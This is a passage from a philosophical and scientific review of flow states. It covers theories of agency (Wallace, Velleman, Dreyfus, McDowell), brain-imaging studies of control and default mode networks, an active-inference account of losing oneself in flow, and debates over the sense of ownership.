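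Wallace replies that two things can fail to be identical without being wholly distinct. A ballet is not identical to several dancers moving about, since the same dancers could move about without performing it. But the ballet isn't a further item on the stage, and it would be silly to ask what it contributes beyond what the dancers do. The dancers' movements explain why there is a ballet, and not the reverse. Philosophers call this relation grounding. In Wallace's view, suitably arranged mental events ground a person's agency in the same way, and her agency grounds the fact that she is an agent.

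Wallace also has a new explanation of alienation, based on how well the process that produces an action is connected to the rest of the person's mind. Frankfurt, Watson and, in 1992, Velleman had looked instead for a privileged part of the mind that could stand in for the agent. Wallace gives the example of a man with a compulsion to check the gas stove. The man loves his family and sometimes even approves of checking. He can do it skilfully, keeping a hot pan well away from the cat as he reaches for the knob. But his other attitudes make no difference to whether he checks, so he is not fully the agent of the checking. Wallace suspects that people are less free and less responsible the more independent such a process is of their other attitudes.

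He offers this only as a sketch and doesn't specify how much of a mind has to be connected, or how closely. It still fits skilled action better than the earlier theories do. No part of the guitarist reviews her desires during the solo, but what she plays depends on the drummer, her taste, her memory of last night's set and her wish not to drown out the singer. She would stop if she smelled smoke. By Wallace's standard, the solo is hers. But deep absorption may weaken some of these connections. The painters Csikszentmihalyi watched kept working through hunger and tiredness, so a painter might be fully the agent of each brushstroke but less fully the agent of working until midnight.

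### Letting self-regulation lapse

By 2007 Velleman had changed his view of absorbed action. In *The Way of the Wanton*, he presented Frankfurt's theory as a first step towards the *Zhuangzi*.

Velleman's argument starts with thirst. A thirsty man may find himself staring at a jug of water on a waiter's tray before he has noticed that he is thirsty. He may also look for a drink knowing why he wants one. Or he may dwell on his dry throat so much that he has to tell himself to stop thinking about it and get a drink. As he attends more to his thirst, he attends less to the water. Velleman remarks that "I am thirsty" is not an especially thirsty thought. Reflecting on a desire is a separate activity with a different motive, and it distances the man, as the one reflecting, from himself as the one who wants the water.

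Frankfurt had supposed that people make a desire their own by forming an attitude to it. Velleman argues that reflection is what separates people from their desires, and that wholeheartedly endorsing a desire reconnects them with it. On his view, someone too engrossed to reflect was never separated from the desire. He found this condition in Csikszentmihalyi's reports of flow and in the artisans of the *Zhuangzi*, such as Cook Ding and Woodworker Qing. Qing forgets first about rewards, then about praise and blame, and finally that he has a body with four limbs.

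An artisan in this state has no second-order volitions at work, which is how Frankfurt defined a wanton. *Is Zhuangzi a Wanton?* attributes to Velleman the idea that the skilled sage is a "higher" wanton. One way to reconstruct the reasoning is this:

1. People regulate themselves by stepping back from their motives and approving or rejecting them.
2. Stepping back divides a person's attention and takes some of it away from the action.
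3. Someone who has practised regulating herself until she acts well unprompted no longer needs to step back each time.
4. She can therefore let self-regulation lapse and act wholeheartedly, and she keeps the ability to resume it.

Frankfurt's addict never reaches the third step, because he has no self-regulation to practise or suspend. During a single absorbed minute, he and the artisan might have equally little to say about their motives, but they would respond differently if something went wrong. Similarly, a lifeguard and a sunbather may sit equally still, but only the lifeguard has the training to go in if a swimmer gets into trouble. If the guitarist came to believe that the volume was hurting someone's ears, she could decide that she should not act on her wish for a big finish, whereas the addict would change course only if another desire became stronger.

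The lifeguard also raises a problem for Velleman, because lifeguards have to keep watching the water. If the artisan's self-regulation has lapsed completely, it is hard to see what prompts her to resume it, and if something in her is still keeping watch, the lapse is not complete. I think the best answer is that reflection lapses while a simpler kind of monitoring continues. A tangled joint can slow Cook Ding down even if he has not been checking on himself at every cut, just as a smoke alarm can wake a sleeper who was not thinking about fires. If so, Velleman's argument shows that skilled people can do without reflective self-awareness for a while, but not that they can do without supervision.

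Interpreters of the *Zhuangzi* have allowed for these interruptions. *Flow and Wonder in the Zhuangist Ideal of Wandering* argues that flow cannot continue unbroken, and that people need detached reflection when a difficulty stops them. It identifies the emotion of such moments as wonder, which prompts a creative response to whatever is strange. *Is Zhuangzi a Wanton?* takes up Velleman's proposal but gives the sage two roles, observer and performer.

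Velleman also claimed that the *Zhuangzi* and Csikszentmihalyi advise people to transcend what makes them human, since Frankfurt took reflection on one's own desires to be the mark of humanity. *Zhuangzi, Emotions, and the Good Life* instead treats high-performance activity as the fullest use of human powers of agency. The second reading is more plausible for the artisans. A wheelwright in the *Zhuangzi* says that he cannot put his knack into words or teach it to his son, but acquiring it took a lifetime of human attention.

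### Whether thought spoils the stroke

Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, held a more extreme view of skill. In his account, beginners follow rules about matters such as when to change gear. With experience, the brain sorts situations into finer and finer classes, each linked to a response. Experts see the situation, and it draws the right movement out of them without their applying rules or choosing among options. Dreyfus called this absorbed coping and claimed that it has no place for thought, writing that "mindedness is the enemy of embodied coping" (quoted in Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues, 2011, *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*).

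Dreyfus's favourite example was Chuck Knoblauch, a second baseman for the New York Yankees who lost the ability to make easy throws to first base. Dreyfus thought the problem was that easy throws gave Knoblauch time to think, since he still did well when he had to throw at once. Sian Beilock and colleagues found some support for this in the laboratory, where experienced golfers putted less accurately while monitoring their own swing than while listening for a particular sound.

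John McDowell replied that these failures show only that thought can disrupt an activity when it is detached from it, not that thought was absent while the activity went well. He compared a person and a dog each catching a frisbee. Their movements may be equally quick and unreflective, but the person has a concept of what she is doing and, if asked, can say what it is without having to find out. She needs a concept only for the catch, not for each movement of her fingers. McDowell accused Dreyfus of "a dualism of embodiment and mindedness" that recalled Descartes, because if the body acts by itself when it acts best, the person seems to be something separate from it.

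McDowell and Dreyfus disagreed partly because they meant different things by "thought". McDowell meant a standing ability to understand what one is doing, and Dreyfus meant an activity that takes time and attention. But they also disagreed about whether that ability is at work during the catch. Dreyfus could say that the question pulls the catcher out of her absorption, so her answer describes a state the question produced. An experiment can't easily settle this, because asking her interrupts her. But the speed of her answer somewhat supports McDowell. If she had been a bystander to her own catch, she would have had to look at the frisbee in her hand and work out what had happened, as the split-brain patient did with the shovel.

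### What experts go on adjusting

Sutton and colleagues accept Dreyfus's criticism of the idea that experts consult an inner rulebook. But they think he kept that idea's worst assumption, that thinking must be slow, deliberate and separate from movement, and only switched to favouring movement over thinking. They argue that through training, experts build flexible links between what they know and what they do, which let them use memories, plans and decisions to guide a movement without spelling it out.

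Their main example is a cricketer facing a ball at 140 kilometres an hour. The ball travels about 18 metres to reach the batter, who has a little under half a second to respond, too little time to deliberate. Yet an elite batter can steer the ball through a narrow gap between fielders, and the shot reflects the state of the match, the condition of the pitch and previous encounters with the same bowler. A fixed reflex could not take all of that into account.

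Dreyfus could answer that years of practice have already built this sensitivity into the batter's responses. Sutton and colleagues reply that conditions change in ways nobody could have rehearsed, so experts must also be able to switch styles during a performance. They point out that many experts deliberately resist becoming automatic, because acting automatically limits how finely they can adjust. For example, a skier who notices the snow freezing as the sun leaves the slope will turn differently.

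The most experienced cricketer in Sutton and colleagues' pilot interviews said that he tells himself to watch the ball and play straight before every delivery, just as the bowler reaches the final stride. Dreyfus might have predicted that only beginners need such maxims. This one also misdescribes expert play, because expert batters look away from the ball earlier than novices do, towards where they expect it to bounce. Sutton and colleagues suggest that the words serve more to reset attention and mood than to instruct. They describe jazz pianists using similar phrases, such as a reminder to sing while playing.

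The cricketer may be wrong about what helps him, since athletes also keep superstitious habits, and one interview is very little evidence. He also says the words before the ball leaves the bowler's hand, so his habit is compatible with half a second of thoughtless coping after that. Dreyfus may be right about that half-second but wrong about the whole innings, which can last for hours. During an innings, a batter decides which bowler to attack and when to take fewer risks, and these decisions affect strokes that he has no time to think about. The golfers who putted badly had to attend to a detail of the swing that practice had made automatic. A golfer who attends to the slope of the green is also thinking, and presumably putts better for it.

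Bergamin's bassist, who thought about something else while his hands produced a difficult sound, still supervised them to some extent. He chose where to direct his attention, partly to avoid interfering with his fingers.

The newest review of this research also supports a mixture. In *The dynamic entanglement of bodily and cognitive aspects of skill*, Kimmel (2026) observes that experts outside the laboratory fluidly combine several kinds of competence or switch between them. He considers theories of skill too limited whether they emphasise knowledge and inference or the continuous coupling of senses and movement. He surveys how bodily skill shapes, and is shaped by, imagery, strategy, explicit knowledge and thinking about one's own thinking. He also opposes attempts to explain all higher thought as a more elaborate version of bodily coping. In his view, planning is a different kind of process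 that experts integrate with their movements. He recommends investigating this integration through fine-grained studies of particular performances, which would test Dreyfus's account better than the Knoblauch and frisbee examples do.

None of this requires a central executive. Many processes could produce a batter's assessment of the match, and the assessment could affect a stroke simply by making some movements more likely. But the research counts against the idea that nothing else an expert knows guides their movements.

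It also bears on the experience claim. Dreyfus thought that experts lose self-awareness entirely. Dow (2015), in *Just doing what I do*, argues that experts remain aware of their agency as they enter flow, while they are immersed in it and as they come out. If he is right, an expert may have no thoughts about herself and still be aware of acting. The guitarist would then fit the modest version of the experience claim, that she can play without thinking of herself as in control, but not a version in which the notes seem to come from nowhere.

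### Credit for a solo, blame for a missed alarm

We can test these theories against how people assign credit and blame. Suppose two guitarists play the same fine solo, one planning each phrase a bar ahead and the other in flow. Audiences don't applaud the second guitarist less, and a singer would be equally annoyed with either one for drowning out the vocals.

Dreyfus has trouble explaining this. If the situation draws the notes out of an expert who is neither thinking nor choosing, it is hard to say what she deserves credit for. He could praise her for the years of practice that made her responsive, which would be partly right. But the same practice lies behind her dull solos and her brilliant ones, so this answer implies that she deserves equal credit for both.

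*Bodily minded skill*, published in *Synthese* in March 2026, argues that if flow were mindless, the intuition that people in flow deserve credit would be seriously threatened. Drawing on active inference, a theory of how the brain predicts and acts, the article instead describes flow as an exercise of bodily minded skill in which consciousness plays a central part. A recent framework for assigning credit still leaves it unclear how much these people deserve, because it overlooks the role of "subdoxastic" intentions and desires in skilful activity. With these added, the article concludes that people in flow are just as intentional, skilful and creditable as anyone else who achieves the same material outcome.

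In 1978 the philosopher Stephen Stich introduced the term "subdoxastic", meaning below the level of belief, for states that influence what people believe and do but that people cannot report or reason freely from. For example, the brain judges distance using tiny differences between the images in the two eyes. Most people don't know what those differences are, and nobody gets credit for detecting them.

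This makes the appeal to subdoxastic intentions risky. A state that represents the next note and guides the finger towards it would explain how the guitarist can play that note purposefully without having thought about it. The standard causal theory left this unexplained, since she has no time to form an ordinary intention for each note. But something similar must have guided the man who put on his Wellington boots when he went to his garage to drive to work, because his hands found the boots, opened them and pulled them on in the right order. If a subdoxastic intention were enough to make an action intentional, he would have put his boots on as intentionally as the guitarist played her solo, yet he would say that he had not meant to put them on at all.

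The two cases differ in how the low-level states relate to what each person wants. The guitarist's states serve her intention to build the chorus, and would change if she decided to end it early. The man's states conflict with his intention to drive to work, and control his hands only because he has lost track of that intention. Wallace's test gives the right answer, because the boots routine was running independently of nearly everything else the man cared about that morning. Ismael's test, that an activity is mine if I could bring it under deliberate control, also works, provided that "could" means that I would have noticed a reason to. Subdoxastic intentions therefore help to explain how a person in flow acts skilfully, but an explanation of why she deserves the credit must mention the intentions and values that she can report.

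The claim that the absorbed guitarist deserves exactly as much credit as anyone else with the same result also seems too strong, because people give credit for more than results. Flow does not change her responsibility for the outcome, and her solo is worth as much as the planned one as a piece of music. But if a third guitarist plays it in the first week after breaking a finger, struggling with every bar, many people will think that the third guitarist deserves extra credit for the effort.

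Blame is harder, because people in flow tend to go wrong by missing things. A surgeon might be so absorbed in a delicate row of stitches that she fails to hear an alarm for falling blood pressure. She has not decided to ignore it, and nothing in her is weighing it against the stitches. If she were a wanton in Frankfurt's sense, there would be little more to say. But as one of Velleman's higher wantons, she knows how to regulate her attention and has let that regulation lapse, so her colleagues can ask whether that was a sensible time to do so. If an anaesthetist is watching the monitors, as one normally would be, the surgeon can reasonably give the stitches her whole attention. If she has sent the anaesthetist out of the room, she is to blame, even though she is no longer thinking about herself when the alarm goes off.

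## 2003 onward: what happens to self and control in the brain during flow

When a surgeon forgets herself while stitching, her brain is presumably working differently from usual. Brain recordings might show whether the regions that normally exert control become less active during flow, and perhaps also what happens to her self-awareness.

Researchers have concentrated on two brain networks, which are sets of separate regions whose activity tends to rise and fall together. The default mode network lies largely along the midline of the brain and includes the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, and the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back. It is typically active when people rest, daydream or think about themselves. The frontoparietal control network joins the outer parts of the frontal lobes, especially the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, to parts of the parietal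 lobes behind them. When people concentrate on something demanding, this network is active and the default mode network usually becomes less active.

Van der Linden, Tops and Bakker (2021), in *Go with the flow*, suggest that these two networks, together with a salience network that helps switch between them, produce the deep engagement and lack of self-reflection in flow. They call the control network by a common name, the central executive network, which is misleading here. The network consists of many regions, and the name doesn't imply that one of them directs the rest.

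### Quiet frontal lobes or synchronised networks

In *Functional neuroanatomy of altered states of consciousness* (2003), Dietrich proposed that dreaming, meditation, hypnosis, endurance running and various drug states have a common cause. He argued that in all of them the prefrontal cortex temporarily stops working normally, and he called this transient hypofrontality.

A year later he extended the idea to flow. *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games*, a 2020 review, sets out his reasoning. The brain has an explicit system, which follows rules that people can put into words and depends on the frontal lobes. It also has an implicit system, which contains skills that people cannot put into words and depends mainly on the basal ganglia, deep inside the brain. Flow is automatic and feels effortless, so Dietrich concluded that the implicit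 system must be in control and that the brain must first inhibit the explicit one. If he is right, people lose awareness of themselves in flow because the regions they use to think about themselves are among those inhibited.

René Weber and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2009, the synchronization theory of flow. They started from the intense concentration and enjoyment that people report during flow. They proposed that flow occurs when the brain's attention networks and its reward network synchronize, which happens when a challenge matches a person's skill. Synchronized networks supposedly use less energy, which would explain why hard tasks can feel easy.

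Dietrich's theory implies that the frontal control regions become less active in flow, whereas Weber's implies that they stay active and that their activity rises and falls in step with activity in the reward network.

### Sums in a scanner

In 2014, Martin Ulrich and colleagues tried to produce flow with mental arithmetic. *The brain in flow*, a 2022 review by Alameda, Sanabria and Ciria, describes the experiment. Twenty-seven men added numbers while a scanner measured blood flow in their brains. The sums were far too easy in the boredom condition and far too hard in the overload condition. In the flow condition, a computer kept adjusting the difficulty to match each man's performance. Each condition had three blocks of about three minutes, in random order, and after each block the men answered nine questions about how it had felt.

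In the flow condition, activity was higher in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which helps with cognitive control, and in the putamen, part of the basal ganglia. It was lower in the medial prefrontal cortex and in the amygdala, which responds to threat and strong emotion. Ulrich and colleagues interpreted the lower medial prefrontal activity as a sign that the men were thinking less about themselves.

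Ulrich, Keller and Grön (2016) describe the shorter set of questions used in their later studies in *Dorsal Raphe Nucleus Down-Regulates Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Experience of Flow*. After the scan, 23 male students rated three statements from 1 to 7 for each condition: that they would love to do such sums again, that the demands matched their ability, and that they were thrilled. For each statement, the researchers doubled the flow rating and subtracted the boredom and overload ratings. Ratings of 2 for boredom, 6 for flow and 3 for overload would give a score of 12 − 2 − 3 = 7. They added the three scores to get a flow index.

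Neither these statements nor the nine questions in the 2014 study mention losing awareness of oneself. So the claim that the men thought less about themselves rests on the scans alone, and the medial prefrontal cortex has other functions. Alameda and colleagues call this reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a region and concludes that a particular mental process must be under way. They note that people also use the default mode network for some complex thinking, such as decisions based on internal rules.

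In the 2016 study, Ulrich and colleagues also asked what quietens the medial prefrontal cortex. They suspected the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small group of brainstem cells that supplies serotonin. They compared 64 models of how the regions might influence one another and averaged the best ones. The estimated influence of the raphe nucleus on the medial prefrontal cortex was −0.52 in the flow condition, −0.41 under overload and −0.16 under boredom, where a more negative number means stronger suppression. Flow differed significantly from boredom but not from overload, so the suppression might reflect hard work as much as flow.

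*EEG Correlates of the Flow State* has the same limitation. Sixteen people did similar sums while electrodes recorded their brain waves. Theta waves at the front of the head, which researchers associate with cognitive control, were stronger in both the flow and overload conditions than in the boredom condition.

The basic activity pattern seems reliable. Ulrich, Niemann and Grön (2022), in *The neural signatures of the psychological construct “flow”*, repeated the experiment with 41 other men. Again the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was most active at matched difficulty, and the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala were least active. But because of an error in one of the three flow questions, they could not fully check whether the men had felt flow.

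The meaning of this pattern is less certain. Alameda and colleagues point to evidence that people try hardest at medium difficulty, since very easy sums don't require effort and people give up on very hard ones. Effort alone could therefore make control regions most active in the flow condition. They also doubt that many people enter flow while adding numbers for three minutes inside a noisy, cramped scanner. I find both objections persuasive. We learn a good deal from the arithmetic studies about people working at the limit of their ability, but those people may or may not have been in flow.

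Taken at face value, the results fit neither theory well. Dietrich would not expect more active control regions. Synchronization theory requires an active reward network, but the 2022 study found that the ventral striatum, a central part of that network, was least active in the flow condition.

Richard Huskey and colleagues tested synchronization theory more directly by having 18 people play a video game in a scanner at three levels of difficulty. The players also had to react to occasional signals unrelated to the game. They reacted most slowly when the difficulty matched their skill, which suggests that the game was taking up most of their attention. Control regions and the putamen were also more active at that level. However, Alameda and colleagues report that a further analysis of the same recordings found no stronger connections between the control and reward networks, which the theory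 treats as central to flow.

### Thirty-two guitarists

Improvising musicians are better subjects, because many of them know flow well and seek it out. Limb and Braun (2008), in *Neural Substrates of Spontaneous Musical Performance*, scanned professional jazz pianists as they improvised and as they played music they had thoroughly learned. During improvisation, large parts of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were less active, as Dietrich would expect, but part of the medial prefrontal cortex was more active.

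This is the reverse of the arithmetic result on both counts. Limb and Braun connect activity in the medial prefrontal cortex with behaviour that comes from within rather than in response to an outside stimulus. If that activity always meant thinking about oneself, the pianists would have become more self-absorbed when they improvised. Limb and Braun also compared two kinds of playing, not different levels of flow.

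*Creative flow as optimized processing* (Kounios, 2024) reports an experiment that did compare more and less flow. According to Drexel University, 32 jazz guitarists each improvised on six songs over recorded drums, bass and piano, and rated how much flow they had felt in each. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity as they played. Four jazz experts later judged the 192 solos for creativity. The researchers measured experience by the number of public performances each guitarist had given, according to Scientific American.

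The experiment tested two explanations of creative flow. The first is that the default mode network generates ideas under the direction of the control network. The second is that years of practice build a specialised network for producing music, which works best when the control network does not intervene.

The results favoured the second explanation. During high-flow solos, players had less activity in the superior frontal gyri, which the researchers regard as a control region. Experienced players also had less activity at the back of the default mode network and more in areas involved in hearing. Less experienced players felt flow less often and less intensely, and neither their default mode network nor their control network changed reliably with it.

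This design avoids the main weakness of the arithmetic studies, because everyone did the same kind of task in every solo. But a guitarist may feel more flow on songs they find easier, so difficulty could still affect the results. Scalp electrodes also locate activity less precisely than a scanner does, especially deep in the brain.

Some causal evidence also supports the idea that experienced players do better with less frontal control. In *Anodal tDCS to Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Performance*, researchers applied a weak current to the scalp, meant to make the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex more excitable. It helped novice jazz improvisers but hindered experts, which fits the view that novices still need the control network and experts no longer do. But the experiment measured how well people played, not whether they were in flow, and Alameda and colleagues warn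 that other effects of this kind of stimulation have failed to replicate.

The guitar study also bears on the mechanism claim. If experts play well while a frontal control region is less active, that region probably isn't choosing every note, which makes it hard to identify as the central executive. But the region is still active, and it could decide when to end a solo, as a supervisor would. The phrase "letting go" also implies that the system had control to release. The results therefore fit a control network that supervises experts less closely than novices.

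### Nine studies

The table sets the musicians beside the people doing sums and playing games.

| What researchers compared | Frontal control regions | Default mode regions |
|---|---|---|
| Sums at matched difficulty with easier and harder sums | More active | Less active |
| Jazz pianists improvising with the same pianists playing learned music | Less active | Medial prefrontal cortex more active |
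| High-flow with low-flow guitar solos | Less active | Less active at the back, in experienced players only |
| Tetris at matched difficulty with easy Tetris | More active in two studies, no link with flow in a third | Not measured |

The three Tetris studies summarised by Alameda and colleagues had different results, even though they all used the same method to measure oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain. The largest, with 35 people, found no link. Endurance running was one of Dietrich's original examples, but a study of 11 ultramarathon runners doesn't settle the matter either. During a six-hour run, their reported flow rose in the first hour and then fell. A brain rhythm that the researchers used as a sign of frontal activity dropped in the first hour and stayed low, but the runners with the largest drops did not report more flow.

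Alameda and colleagues found 25 studies with 471 participants in all, nearly three quarters of them men. More than half of the studies had fewer than 20 participants. The researchers concluded that the evidence was too sparse and inconsistent to decide between the theories.

In a more recent review, *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*, Barnett and Vasiu (2026) argue more confidently that these two networks, which usually work against each other, cooperate during flow, and that this helps people be creative. They found 120 records, read 35 papers in full and kept nine. They rejected 15 of the others because their researchers had neither produced nor measured flow.

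Two of the nine studies they kept had not done so either. One scanned people while they thought of unusual uses for everyday objects, and the other scanned people at rest and used the scans to predict their creativity. These two studies supply nearly all the evidence that the default mode and control networks cooperate. Their findings may well be right about creativity, but they cannot show what happens in flow.

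The studies that did involve flow suggest the opposite, if they suggest anything. In one, 41 men did a task that was sometimes too easy, sometimes too hard and sometimes well matched to their skill. When the difficulty matched their skill, the insula, a hub of the salience network, became more strongly connected with the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but not with the medial prefrontal cortex. The guitar study, also among the nine, tested the idea of a supervised default mode network and found evidence against it. Outside the nine, *Functional network connectivity during Jazz improvisation* found weak connections between networks, and less involvement of the control network, when musicians improvised.

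Barnett and Vasiu suggest, more usefully, that the outer parts of the frontal lobes may stay active because people need them to concentrate, while the middle becomes less active because people have stopped thinking about themselves. Experts can then manage with less activity in some of the outer parts too. This fits the arithmetic results and most of the guitar results, but not the increased activity in the pianists' medial prefrontal cortex. It is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, "hypofrontality" is too crude a word for these changes.

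To test it, researchers need recordings of the same person doing the same task at the same difficulty, both in and out of flow. Alameda and colleagues recommend this design and praise an experiment that comes close to it. In that experiment, 29 people played a shooting game for an hour and afterwards picked out the periods when they had been in flow, about 14 per cent of the time. During those periods, part of the frontal lobe responded less to irrelevant sounds, and a surgeon who doesn't hear an alarm may be in a similar state.

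### Choosing the next phrase

Even perfect brain recordings would not explain why absorption makes people forget themselves. *Forgetting ourselves in flow* (Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues, 2024) starts from the puzzle that people in flow report losing their sense of self, even though their movements have the results they expect, which should strengthen it.

Their answer draws on active inference, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. If a prediction fails, the brain can revise it, or the person can act to make it come true. A violinist who hears a flat note can accept that she is flat, or she can move her finger until she hears the note she expected.

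People also have to choose between courses of action, which the theory calls policies. The brain gives each policy a score called its expected free energy, G, and favours the policy with the lowest score:

G = − expected information gain − expected log preference

The expected information gain is how much the person expects to learn about the state of the world. The expected log preference measures how well the likely results suit them. The theory treats the results a person prefers as the ones their brain expects, so each result has a probability. The expected log preference is the average logarithm of these probabilities. It is never above zero, and a value nearer to zero means the likely results suit the person better.

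Suppose a guitarist is choosing between a phrase she has never tried and one that she knows will fit the chords:

| Policy | Information gain | Log preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar phrase | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Familiar phrase | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1 |

She would learn more from the unfamiliar phrase, but the familiar one has the lower score. If habit favours neither phrase, the theory makes the probability of choosing each proportional to e^(−G), so she has about a 60 per cent chance of choosing the familiar one. The unfamiliar phrase would have the lower score only if she expected an information gain above 0.9. A student practising alone might well expect that much, and would then be right to experiment.

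The theory also uses a measure of confidence called precision, which is one divided by the variance of a prediction. If the guitarist's string bends usually land within about 2 hundredths of a semitone of the note she wants, and a beginner's within about 10, her variance is roughly 4 and the beginner's 100, so her precision is 25 times as high. According to the theory, paying attention to something means giving high precision to the information from it.

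Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues use these ideas to explain flow in five steps:

1. A familiar setting, such as a concert hall, makes a trained player highly confident about what her movements will do and what she wants to hear.
2. She therefore has little to learn about the effects of her actions, and the policies that win are the ones with good results.
3. The task is difficult and keeps changing, so she has to give nearly all her attention to what she is hearing and feeling now.
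4. For the same reason, she can't usefully plan far ahead. She trusts that she will know what to do when the next moment comes.
5. With no attention to spare and no distant future to plan for, she stops representing herself as an object of thought.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose that each phrase the guitarist plans has a 90 per cent chance of still suiting the music when she gets to it. If she plans ten phrases ahead, the chance that all of them will suit it is only about 35 per cent. She does better to choose one phrase, listen to the drummer and then choose the next.

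A shorter plan makes her forget herself because she can make it without picturing herself. When she thinks about next summer's tour, she is likely to picture herself on a stage, tired or nervous or pleased with the crowd, which means representing herself in another time and place. To choose the next phrase, she needs to know only where her fingers are and what the chord is. Remembering last year's tour also involves picturing herself, and she has no attention left for that either.

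But a short planning horizon would not be enough without the third step. Flow also has to fill a person's attention. A nervous player can think "I look ridiculous" without planning any further ahead. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues point out that someone reaching for a coffee cup plans that movement no further ahead than the guitarist plans hers, yet can think about lunch while reaching, because the movement takes so little attention.

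The account also explains how flow ends. If a violinist's note is slightly flat, she corrects it with a small movement and carries on. If she plays the wrong note, she no longer knows what to do next and has to plan. She then becomes aware of herself again, perhaps with embarrassment. If the music is too easy, she can predict it far in advance, and her mind can wander. A dancer may drop out of flow without missing a step, as the philosopher and former ballet dancer Barbara Montero did when she told herself she was going to nail the next balance.

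This explanation is attractive but has little support so far. The brain evidence that Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues cite is mainly the lower default mode network activity in the arithmetic studies, which is subject to the same doubts about difficulty and effort. They also concede that their diagram of the model doesn't properly represent short-range planning, which is central to the explanation.

The active inference account also seems to conflict with Melnikoff and colleagues' theory of flow as information, which predicts that someone who is certain to succeed will feel little flow. In the active inference account, a musician in flow is already confident about the effects of her movements. Both could be true if she is sure what each finger will do but not how the whole solo will turn out. Experimenters could test this by varying the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

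Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues mostly avoid the word "agent" because they don't want to suggest that a separate thing inside the person does the acting, but their formula for scoring policies doesn't specify what does the scoring. Their account is therefore neutral on the mechanism claim, as is Melnikoff and colleagues' theory.

### The light in the refrigerator

Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues think people in flow still have pre-reflective self-awareness, a tacit sense that an experience is one's own, which doesn't involve thinking about oneself. In flow this sense is bodily. A guitarist in flow isn't thinking about her hands, but she feels the music through them and feels capable and in control. Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues even claim that this feeling of the body as an agent is more prominent in flow than in everyday life. They quote the jazz pianist David Sudnow, who wrote, "I sing with my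 fingers, so to speak".

Sá Pereira (2026), in *For-me-ness*, argues mainly against the philosopher Dan Zahavi, who holds that all experiences come with a minimal sense of being mine. Sá Pereira accepts that people see the world from where their bodies are and that they normally call their experiences their own, but doubts that they also feel this ownership all the time.

Absorption looks like a good test of whether experience always includes a sense of ownership, since many people describe it as a loss of self. One typical report is that "it was as if I wasn't there anymore, only the playing remained". Zahavi can reply that the musician lost only reflective self-awareness and kept an unnoticed sense of ownership. Sá Pereira answers with an old comparison to a refrigerator light. Someone who finds the light on every time they open the door might conclude that it stays on when the door is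 shut. Similarly, people who ask themselves whether an experience is theirs will always find that it is, but perhaps only because they asked. If so, the quick answer that McDowell expected from his frisbee catcher may show only that asking the question quickly produces a sense of ownership.

Sá Pereira offers a different explanation of how people know afterwards that an experience was theirs. The brain tracks where things are relative to the body, such as the string under the left hand, and can do so without any feeling of ownership. After the solo, the guitarist uses the traces this leaves, along with what she knows about herself, to conclude that she was the one playing.

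This explanation shows that reports of absorption don't require a constant feeling of ownership, but it doesn't show that no such feeling exists. Sá Pereira says the reports can't refute Zahavi either. If every report of losing oneself counts as a report of losing only reflective self-awareness, no report could count against Zahavi's theory. Sá Pereira considers this a fault in the theory, and I agree, because a theory about how experience feels should rule out some descriptions of it.

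Sá Pereira also cites the quieter default mode network in flow as indirect evidence. This doesn't help much, because that network is associated with explicit thinking about oneself, which Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues agree is lost. To challenge their view with brain data, researchers would first need to establish a marker of the tacit sense of self outside flow.

A better test in the article concerns people whose sense of ownership is disrupted. If a single sense of ownership runs through all experience, damaging it should affect everything at once. If ownership depends on several separate processes, people should be able to lose it for some experiences and keep it for others. Sá Pereira argues that disorders such as depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from their own bodies, thoughts or surroundings, show the second pattern. Zahavi could answer that a patient who says "this arm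 doesn't feel like mine" still has the strange experience as their own. But unless he also says what a loss of that deeper ownership would look like, his theory is no easier to test.

The claim that people in flow have an especially strong bodily sense of agency is easier to test, because it implies a difference between flow and other states. Suppose that expert guitarists play through a computer that occasionally replaces one of their notes with another that suits the music equally well. The experimenter sometimes stops them and asks whether they played the last note. Before some of these questions, the experimenter shows them a false message about whether the computer replaced it. If Parvizi-Wayne and colleagues are right, the false messages should mislead players less often in flow than at other times, on music of the same difficulty. If players work out only afterwards whether they played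 a note, the messages should mislead them about as often in flow as out of it, much as a well-timed word misled Wegner's students about the swan.

If players in flow were easily misled about whether a note was theirs, that would be strong evidence against a vivid sense of agency at the time. Correct answers would be weaker evidence for one, because players might be relying on a record that the brain had kept without any feeling.

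## 2007 onward: tracing distributed control through whole nervous systems

Active inference gives a formula for ranking the phrases a guitarist might play next, but doesn't specify what in her brain does the ranking. In 2007 the neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed that the brain starts preparing several actions at once and that these compete until one wins, so it doesn't need a separate ranking stage. He called this the affordance competition hypothesis. An affordance is an opportunity for action in the surroundings, such as a mug handle that can be gripped.

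Cisek thought that the brain areas that prepare movements also do much of the deciding, whereas on the older view the brain recognises what is there, decides what to do, and only then works out the movement. On Cisek's account, someone who sees a mug of coffee and a glass of water begins to prepare a reach for each. Cells that prepare one reach inhibit cells that prepare the other, while signals about thirst, habit and taste from elsewhere in the brain strengthen one group.

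Cisek and John Kalaska had already found evidence for this in monkeys. A monkey saw a red spot and a blue spot on opposite sides, waited, and then saw a colour that indicated which spot to reach for. During the wait, cells in its premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, were active for both reaches. Once the colour appeared, the cells for the correct reach became more active and the others fell quiet. So the monkey's brain prepared both reaches before the monkey could know which to make. But because the colour determined the choice, the recordings don't show what weighs the options when there is no such signal.

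Scientific American's *You Have a Hive Mind* similarly describes the brain as representing many possible actions in parallel and suppressing all but one. It adds that people with frontal lobe damage lose this suppression, which suggests that the competition between actions depends partly on the frontal lobes. Cisek also thought that the prefrontal cortex and the basal ganglia bias the competition, so his hypothesis leaves room for supervision.

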